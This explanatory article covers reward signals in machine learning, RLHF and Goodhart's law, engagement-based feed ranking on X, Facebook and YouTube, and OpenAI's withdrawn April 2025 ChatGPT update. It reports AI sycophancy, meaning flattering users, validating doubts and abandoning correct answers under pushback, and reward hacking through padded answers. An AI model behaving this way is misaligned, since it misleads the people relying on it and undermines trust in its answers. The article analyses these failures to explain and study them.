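# Intrinsic and extrinsic reward in AI systems, and the problem of optimising for attention rather than truth

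## Where a reward comes from and what it measures

In machine learning, a reward is a number used in training to make some of a system's outputs or actions more likely and others less likely. An extrinsic reward comes from outside the system, such as a click on a recommended video, a person's rating of a chatbot's reply, or a mark for a correct answer. An intrinsic reward comes from the system's own workings, such as the size of its prediction errors or its confidence in its answers. Neither kind has a fixed relation to truth. Training on clicks or ratings favours whatever people click on or rate highly, and whether that is also true depends on the people and the setting. Training on a model's own confidence carries a different risk, since a model can be confident and wrong.

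### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Its simplest methods rest on what the psychologist Edward Thorndike called the Law of Effect, the idea that an action followed by a good result is more likely to be repeated. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes how this is usually arranged. At each step, the learner observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and a component called the critic returns a number, the reward. The critic gives only this score and does not tell the learner which action would have been right.

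The learner chooses actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in a given situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total expected future reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. In backgammon, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A game takes dozens of moves and the reward comes only at the end, so much of the field's research has gone into working out which earlier moves deserve credit. One common method is to have the learner predict its eventual reward and treat a rise in that prediction as a reward in itself, which reinforces a good early move immediately.

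For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the text it writes in reply. The policy is the probability the model gives to each possible reply. Developers normally begin reinforcement learning with a model that has already been trained on a very large collection of writing to predict text, so its policy is sensible before any rewards are given. The rewards then shift the probabilities.

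As Barto stresses, a well-posed problem needs some function from situations to numbers, but the theory does not specify where that function comes from. The same algorithm can therefore use wins, clicks, thumbs-ups or surprise as its reward.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from psychology, where they describe a person's reasons for acting. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define intrinsic motivation as doing something because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsic motivation as doing it because it leads to a separable outcome. A student may do her homework out of curiosity or to win a teacher's approval, and she may work equally hard in both cases. If she works because she thinks the subject matters for her career, she is still extrinsically motivated by this definition, even if nobody imposed that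 goal on her, because she does the work for what it will bring.

In one standard experiment on intrinsic motivation, participants work on a task, some of them for a reward. The experimenter then says that the task is over and leaves them alone with it and with other things to do. Any time they still spend on the task counts as intrinsic motivation. A meta-analysis co-authored by Deci, and cited by Ryan and Deci, found that virtually every type of expected, tangible reward for performance undermined intrinsic motivation.

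Computer scientists borrowed the vocabulary for something narrower. Barto, Singh and Chentanez (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, find the psychologists' distinction awkward because an animal's critic is inside its head. A pat on the head is an outside event, but the nervous system has to turn it into a reward. On their model, all reward is therefore intrinsic, and what psychologists would call extrinsic reward is the part that external events trigger directly. They rewarded their simulated agent for its own surprise, meaning the error in its prediction of a noticeable event such as a light coming on. They contrast this with the ordinary practice of writing a special reward for each new problem, like the 1 and 0 of backgammon.

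Later surveys settled on working definitions of the two terms. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes extrinsic rewards as coming from external sources and relating directly to the task, and intrinsic rewards as often detached from any particular task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) distinguishes the two by the inputs to the reward function. An external reward function uses the state, the action and the state that followed, while an intrinsic one can also use the learner's internal representations and its learned model of the world.

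It is more practical to classify a reward by its inputs. A reward is extrinsic if its value comes from something outside the learner, such as a click, a human rating or a checked answer, and intrinsic if it comes from the learner's own predictions, internal states or outputs. Some rewards are borderline, such as surprise, which requires an outside event that the learner failed to predict. By 2012, Barto had concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum.

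What drops out in the move from psychology to computing is the person's motive. An agent with a surprise reward need not enjoy exploring. Its designers chose a formula, and training made high values of that formula more likely. Yu and colleagues, who sort methods by source as well as by mechanism, list many exploration rewards as human in source and intrinsic in mechanism. The two kinds of reward also combine differently in machines. A common method adds them as a weighted sum:

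total reward = λ × intrinsic reward + (1 − λ) × extrinsic reward

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Paying a person can spoil her interest in a task. Adding an extrinsic term to this sum changes what the system learns to do, but the formula for the intrinsic term stays exactly as it was.

### Who computes the signal, and what it tracks

Knowing the source of a reward leaves open what the reward measures. The commonest signals sort as follows.

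| Signal | Kind | Basis of the number | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click, viewing time | Extrinsic | A user's behaviour | Attention |
| Thumbs-up, choice between two answers | Extrinsic | A person's judgement | Approval |
| Match with a known solution, program test | Extrinsic | A check outside the model | Correctness |
| Prediction error | Intrinsic | The learner's forecast, set against what happened | Surprise |
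| Probability of the model's own answer | Intrinsic | The model's output | Confidence |

Whether a reward is extrinsic or intrinsic does not determine how well it tracks truth. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 23 and a calculator checks its answer. The reward is 1 if the model answers 391 and 0 if it answers 381. This reward is wholly extrinsic, yet it depends only on whether the answer is correct.

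Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to Sydney as the capital of Australia, and its reward is its own confidence. Answering Sydney earns 0.95, while answering Canberra, which is correct, earns at most 0.05. Because the reward doesn't depend on which city is actually the capital, training reinforces the mistake.

*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey, quotes a definition by which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, "independently of their semantics", that is, regardless of what the stimuli mean. Such a reward can register that two things disagree or that one was unexpected. Disagreement and surprise may accompany error often enough to be useful, but neither tests whether a statement is true.

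Outside checks also have gaps. A program test covers only the cases its author thought to write, and a match with the known answer reveals little about the reasoning that produced it. These are failures of coverage that a better test can narrow, whereas more confidence from the same model would not correct the Sydney answer.

### Attention and approval

Attention and approval both come from people and are easy to confuse. Attention is human time and interest. Platforms measure it by clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits, which they collectively call engagement. Approval is a person's expressed liking for an output. It requires a judgement, while a person can give attention just by continuing to look.

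Attention and approval don't always go together. A user may read a long quarrel in the comments to the end and then, if asked, call it a waste of an evening. The same user may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that settled a question in one line, then close the window ten seconds later. Training on attention would reinforce the quarrel, while training on approval would reinforce the short answer.

Ratings and clicks depend on whether something is true only to the extent that the person giving them can tell. If a rater checks an answer before scoring it, the score carries some information about whether the answer is correct. Otherwise the score reflects how the answer read, and a confident, agreeable falsehood can read very well. Clicks are even weaker evidence of truth, because people usually click before they have read anything.

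### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Approval became a training signal for chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps.

1. People compare texts. They see two texts, typically two replies to the same prompt, and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It can then score any text, including texts that no person has ever rated.
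3. Developers train the language model to write texts that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that grows as its probabilities drift from where they started.

Because of the second step, the language model trains on a prediction of people's approval rather than the approval itself. That approval is also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) collects figures from two well-known RLHF projects, in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose between two texts at random. The paper also reports that most studies had recruited their crowdworkers either from the United States alone or from the United States and Southeast Asia, so the approval a model learns to predict depends partly on who was hired.

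Developers can also replace the reward model with a checker that rewards correct answers directly, without human judges. The mathematics of the third step stays the same. According to Fan's preprint *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), training on human preference and training on verified correctness share one objective and differ only in the source of the reward.

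### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants, as clicks do for interest and ratings do for helpfulness. The reward model in RLHF stands in for the ratings, so it is a proxy for a proxy. Korbak and colleagues say that a reward model is always a proxy for the underlying preferences, and they warn that a language model in training can exploit inputs that the reward model scores wrongly.

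The general hazard is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose that longer answers tend to be more thorough, and that raters therefore tend to prefer them. Length then predicts quality fairly well across the answers a model ordinarily writes. But training reinforces whatever scores highest, including padding that adds nothing. Length predicts quality less well once the model has been trained to write long answers for the score. When the measured reward rises but the thing it was meant to measure does not, the outcome is called reward hacking. Yu and colleagues give the same warning about rewards that experts write by hand, since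 the expert has to turn a vague aim into an exact formula and can easily get it wrong.

Intrinsic rewards are proxies too. Barto suggests that animals find exploration rewarding because, over many generations, it contributed to survival and reproduction, though through a long and uncertain chain of causes. He describes simulations in which researchers searched many possible reward functions and judged each by a separate measure of evolutionary fitness. Agents that were also rewarded for activities such as exploration and play could end up fitter than agents rewarded only for meeting basic needs. Training on a proxy can therefore work better than training on the goal itself. This advantage depends on the proxy and the goal staying connected, and Barto expects evolution to build in rewards only for features that held steady across many generations.

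### A flattering answer and an accurate one

The penalty in the third step of RLHF controls how strongly training optimises the proxy. Korbak and colleagues show that without this penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or spreads it over several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. In practice it makes the writing repetitive and less fluent, and it would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

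The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

where β (beta) sets the price of drifting. Fan derives the best policy in a few lines. He requires the probabilities to add up to 1, differentiates the objective with respect to the probability of each answer, and sets the result to zero. For every answer, the logarithm of new probability over old probability must then equal reward divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for all answers. Undoing the logarithm gives

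new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the old probabilities are the prior belief and the reward serves as evidence. A reward fitted to human ratings is evidence that people like the text.

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question. The accurate answer starts at a probability of 0.70 and the flattering one at 0.30. Raters score the accurate answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8, and β is 0.1.

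- Accurate: 0.70 × exp(5) ≈ 0.70 × 148.4 ≈ 103.9
- Flattering: 0.30 × exp(8) ≈ 0.30 × 2,981 ≈ 894.3

The two products add up to about 998.2, so the flattering answer ends with a probability of 894.3 ÷ 998.2, or about 0.90, and the accurate one with about 0.10. The average reward rises from 0.59 to 0.77, so a developer who watched only the reward would see a clear improvement.

The raters' scores differed only modestly, but the small β amplified the difference. Reward models commonly treat the difference between two scores as the log-odds that a person picks one text over the other, so a gap of 0.3 would mean that people choose the flattering answer about 57% of the time. Dividing by a β of 0.1 multiplies that gap by ten. The flattering answer's probability would have risen only to 0.37 with β at 1, but to 0.99 with β at 0.05. The accurate answer remains more likely as long as β stays above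 roughly 0.35, but a penalty that heavy would hold back useful changes as well as harmful ones.

Real models spread their probability over an enormous number of texts, and Fan cautions that practical algorithms need not reach this optimum. Under the formula, an answer with a starting probability of zero also stays at zero, whatever its reward. The formula works the same way for any source of reward. If raters had checked the facts and given 0.8 to the accurate answer and 0.5 to the flattering one, the same calculation would have raised the accurate answer's probability from 0.70 to about 0.98.

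## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social media companies train their ranking systems mainly on what people do, and only a little on what they say they like. One reason is the number of posts. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a 2025 review, puts the number on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) at about 400 million a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. The companies also depend on advertising, so they want people to keep using the platform. Keeping people entertained is too vague a goal for choosing the next post, so platforms use predictions of specific actions instead.

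### How the ranking works

For each post that a user might see, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The model learns from past behaviour how likely a user is to take each action, such as replying to a post. Training corrects its predictions by comparing them with what users actually do. People at the company choose how much each action counts towards a post's total score, which works much like an extrinsic reward. The model can predict these actions perfectly without any information about whether the post is true.

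In August 2026, X released the code that ranks its main feed, along with many of the weights. It held back the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code written with the help of AI, describes a model that makes about sixty predictions per post. The system gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 and shows 35. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying the post's link 20. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* also lists the negative weights, including −43 for marking a post "not interested" and −234 for reporting it.

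The formula multiplies its weights by predicted probabilities, not by counts of past likes or reports. Some readers misread it when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are far rarer than likes, so their predicted probability is small and needs a large weight to make any difference.

Suppose a city publishes its yearly water test. One post accurately reports that the water passed, and another falsely claims that officials hid a failed result. The weights below come from X, but the probabilities are invented for a single user.

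| Predicted action | Weight | Accurate post: probability | Adds | False post: probability | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 8% | 0.400 |
| Quote | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.4% | 0.080 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.3% | −0.129 |
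| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.115 | | 0.324 |

The false post scores nearly three times as much, even though this user is less likely to like it and more likely to report it. Replies account for most of its lead. Some of those replies may be corrections, which count the same as any other reply.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If a reply counted for 0.5, the same as a like, the accurate post would score 0.070 and the false one −0.036. The negative weights also give some protection, since the false post would fall just below the accurate one if its predicted chance of being reported rose from 0.05% to 0.14%. But this only helps against falsehood if users recognise false posts and report them.

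X adjusts posts' total scores before it shows the feed. For instance, it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account, and it lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts so that one person can't fill the screen. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes no adjustment that tests a post for accuracy.

### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook's best-known change to its ranking weights began as an attempt to make its feed more personal. Mosseri (2018), then the company's head of News Feed, announced it in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook already ranked posts by signals such as reactions, comments and shares. It would now prioritise posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" by predicting which posts a user would want to interact with.

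Facebook assigned points to interactions to measure how meaningful they were. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked company documents, lists 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare and 15 to 30 for a written comment. The reshare and comment values date from January 2018. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook also gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the value of a like. By September 2020, it had cut reactions to between 0 and 2 points.

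A comment earned these points whether it was grateful or furious. The Wall Street Journal (2021) described an email in which Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained about the results. A BuzzFeed post about things that white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. At 15 points each, 16,000 comments would be worth 240,000 points, against 65,000 for the shares. Peretti wasn't a neutral witness, because his business depended on content that spread on Facebook. Still, his example shows how an argument among strangers could score as a meaningful interaction.

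According to an internal note from December 2017 that CNN Business quoted, Facebook put together the first version of the ranking change in just over a month. Staff had asked how research could determine the relative weights of a like and a comment in that time. A company spokeswoman replied that the change was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had already counted in the ranking. She said that it was based on a significant amount of research and that Facebook had tested various versions before launch.

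### From clicks to watch time

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on, but a misleading title or thumbnail can win a click from someone who leaves after a few seconds. In 2012 the company began to favour watch time, the number of minutes people spend viewing. Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin wrote in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016) that ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that viewers didn't finish, so the engineers trained their model to predict how long a person would watch a video if YouTube offered it.

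Suppose 10% of people shown a misleading thumbnail click on it and watch for half a minute, while 4% of people shown an honest one click and watch for ten minutes. The first video ranks higher on clicks, but the second ranks higher on expected watch time, with 0.4 minutes per person shown the thumbnail compared with 0.05. The ranking would be the same if the ten-minute video were an absorbing argument that the moon landing was faked, because watch time penalises misleading thumbnails but not false claims in videos that people keep watching.

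Viewing a post also takes less deliberation than clicking or commenting on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, which discusses the code Twitter released in 2023, warned against rewarding pauses on a post, because people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share. X's 2026 weights include predicted viewing time at 0.004 per second, so about two minutes of it adds as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

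### The audit of Twitter's ranking

It is difficult to prove that engagement ranking spreads hostile posts. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter, found that posts about the opposing political side received more engagement, but its evidence was correlational. People may see hostile posts because they follow accounts that write them, in which case an unranked feed would also contain those posts.

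*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for the same people to separate the algorithm's effect from that of users' own choices. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, hiding them as it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see others like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

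The researchers reported differences in standard deviations (SD), based on how much answers varied for the chronological feed. Tweets picked by the algorithm expressed 0.47 SD more anger than those in the chronological feed, and the difference was 0.75 SD among political tweets alone. The political tweets also scored 0.24 SD higher on both partisanship and out-group animosity, which here means hostility towards either the reader's opponents or the reader's own side. After reading them, people felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results to the readers' own.

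The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since pleasant feelings should bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Across all tweets, participants liked the algorithm's picks slightly better than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform.

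Milli and colleagues measured how divisive the tweets were but did not fact-check them. Readers' emotions don't show whether a tweet is accurate, since an accurate report of corruption may make them furious and a false cure for cancer may make them hopeful. The audit supports the claim that Twitter's ranking amplified anger and partisan hostility in early 2023, but it doesn't show whether the ranking amplified falsehood. The sample also came from an online work platform and was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a 2020 national survey.

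### Experiments that changed the feed

Audits record a feed's content and people's immediate reactions to it. To find out whether a feed changes people's politics, researchers have to alter it and track users over time. Meta let academics do this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other side did not change significantly. Two companion experiments, one removing reshared posts and the other cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third, also found no detectable effect on polarisation.

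The chronological feed also showed people more material from untrustworthy sources, even though it reduced uncivil content on Facebook. So removing the algorithm does not necessarily make a feed more accurate. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study period. The algorithmic feed in the comparison may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual.

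Experiments on X have found that feed ranking can affect political attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. This shifted users' feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reported a 2023 experiment that assigned American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards more conservative positions on some current issues, such as the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly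 changed hostility between the parties.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly. Switching to a chronological feed removes some hostility but adds other political material, and the two effects may offset each other. It also matters when people were asked. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt just after reading a tweet, and such a small reaction may fade within weeks.

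Gauthier and colleagues found another reason why switching the algorithm off may have little effect. Users began following conservative activists they saw in the ranked feed, and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. Nearly everyone in Meta's experiments had used a ranked feed for years, so a chronological feed would still have shown them posts from accounts they followed because of the algorithm.

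None of these experiments changed the feed for everyone. Milli and colleagues point out that rankings also influence what people post, because posters learn what gets seen. If publishers write angrier headlines to suit the algorithm, those headlines also appear in the chronological feed, so comparing the two feeds misses that part of the effect.

### What people click and what they endorse

The platforms' main defence is that engagement shows what people want. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, and one that people report a stated preference. They often trust behaviour more, because people give flattering answers to surveys and then do something else. A viewer may claim to want documentaries but watch football every night. Some evidence also supports the defence. Studies found that viewers of extreme YouTube channels often arrived through subscriptions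 and links from other sites, although critics had long blamed YouTube's recommendations.

Engagement is a weaker sign of what people value when they engage with a post because they object to it. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X professed in 2024 with the values expressed in their feeds. It used a standard psychological list of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and security, and measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Posts from the accounts that people had chosen to follow matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those same posts had a slight negative correlation with users' own, at −0.15. The mismatch was greater for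 Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04, and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Users' likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies barely correlated with those values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). In the ranking weights X published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts that offend them and the algorithm learns to show them more such posts, but they did not test this causally. They also had little data on personal engagement, with 961 labelled actions by 149 people, and probably few of those actions were replies.

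X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, broadly accepted the diagnosis but said the company had since fixed the problem. In a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he called the reply predictor the largest contributor to "ragebait", content designed to provoke anger. He said that X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July 2026, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports instead that the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large rather than 15 times. The increase would also apply to a friend's provocative posts. If the false water claim came from such a friend, its score would rise from 0.324 to 1.524.

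One alternative is to rank by what people say they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users choose the values they wanted in their feeds, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues tried a simpler version, reordering the roughly twenty tweets they had for each person so that the ones the person wanted to see came first. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but most of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side.

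So people's considered preferences can still be partisan, and people can sincerely ask for false claims. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, but they had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. Other proposals give weight to posts that appeal across political divides.

Asking people what they want at least lets them say that they care about accuracy. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first, and they weighed trustworthiness against relevance, which clicks do not record.

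Platforms already collect some stated preferences through short surveys and "show less" buttons. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that using such surveys in ranking can improve user retention. They also cite Piccardi's finding that moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce liking and sharing. But survey answers are scarce, while every visit produces more engagement data, and platforms still rank posts mainly by engagement.

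### Regulation and litigation

Most legal action over engagement-driven design concerns compulsive use, especially by children, rather than the truth of what people see. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act through addictive features, including endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations. California passed a law in 2024 that restricts "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents, and a federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025. More than 40 American states had sued Meta by the end of 2023 over harm to young users. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a young woman's lawsuit over the design of their platforms,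 and both companies disputed the verdict.

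## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that learned to flatter

Social media platforms rank posts mostly by what people do, but OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT on what people say they like, using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. In April 2025 it released an update trained partly on these ratings, and withdrew it within days because the chatbot had become excessively flattering. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them when the evidence does not support it.

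In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who jokingly pitched ChatGPT a café that would serve soggy cereal. ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more worrying replies, in which the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

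### The mix of rewards

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company updates ChatGPT. After training a text-predicting model on examples of good replies, engineers use reinforcement learning with several rewards. The rewards measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which rewards the engineers include and how much weight they give each one.

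The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, fresher data, and improvements to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers that signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI does not explain what the primary signal measured.

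OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of the update's changes may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. It said that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from earlier the same week, gave only one explanation, that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how the company shapes its models, so what was new in April may have been an extra reward based on those ratings.

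Two changes can each pass a test and still fail together. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores an accurate reply higher than a flattering one, two new signals score the flattering reply higher, and the total is a weighted average of the three.

| | Accurate reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Each new signal | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total with one new signal at 30% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
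| Total with both new signals at 30% each | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Engineers who tested either signal alone would see the accurate reply score higher. With both in place, the primary signal has only 40% of the weight and the flattering reply scores higher, although the primary signal itself is unchanged. OpenAI has not disclosed its real weights, and some of its changes involved data and memory rather than rewards, so the real interaction was surely more complicated.

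### The decision to launch

Training produced a sycophantic model, but people at OpenAI chose to release it. Before a launch, the company runs automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, and hands-on sessions with experienced staff that it calls "vibe checks". It also runs A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

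The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh the positive results against a few people's impressions. It released the update based on the results, and later called that "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who spoke to more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymously, add detail about how the company picked this version. Engineers had made many candidates, and those that scored highest on intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. The winner was called HH internally. According to four unnamed employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. An unnamed member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had thought HH seemed off.

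The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three of the employees who spoke to the Times said the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but neither account establishes whether it did.

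OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. Users then got the version from late March, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept that version because it didn't want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding.

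### Return visits as a measure of success

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He said the decision was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, defended it by saying that people return because ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

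OpenAI used the thumbs ratings to train the model. According to the four employees, return visits helped the company choose between finished versions. OpenAI itself mentions only "usage patterns" among its A/B test measures. None of this shows that OpenAI trained the model on return visits or time spent.

Choosing between finished versions also optimises for a measure. A company that trains several models and releases the one people revisit most will tend to release whatever brings people back, whether that is accuracy or praise. This has a much weaker effect than reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model over and over, because the company has only a few candidates to choose from. In April, though, both steps seem to have pushed the same way, as the thumbs reward made agreeable replies more likely and the A/B test then favoured a version that users liked and returned to.

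Return visits also don't reliably show that users benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. In either case, a product team that measured success by counting visits would rate these users as its most successful cases.

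The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. HH alone cannot explain these cases, because it was live for only a few days.

### Why approval favours agreement

Anthropic, the OpenAI competitor that makes the Claude models, had been testing for sycophancy since 2022. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, studied sycophancy in five assistants and examined whether human ratings were partly responsible for it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 27%.

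To find out what raters prefer, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those features. The model predicted about 71% of choices correctly on new pairs. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about 6%. Raters also favoured truthful replies, but this preference conflicts with the preference for agreement when the user is wrong.

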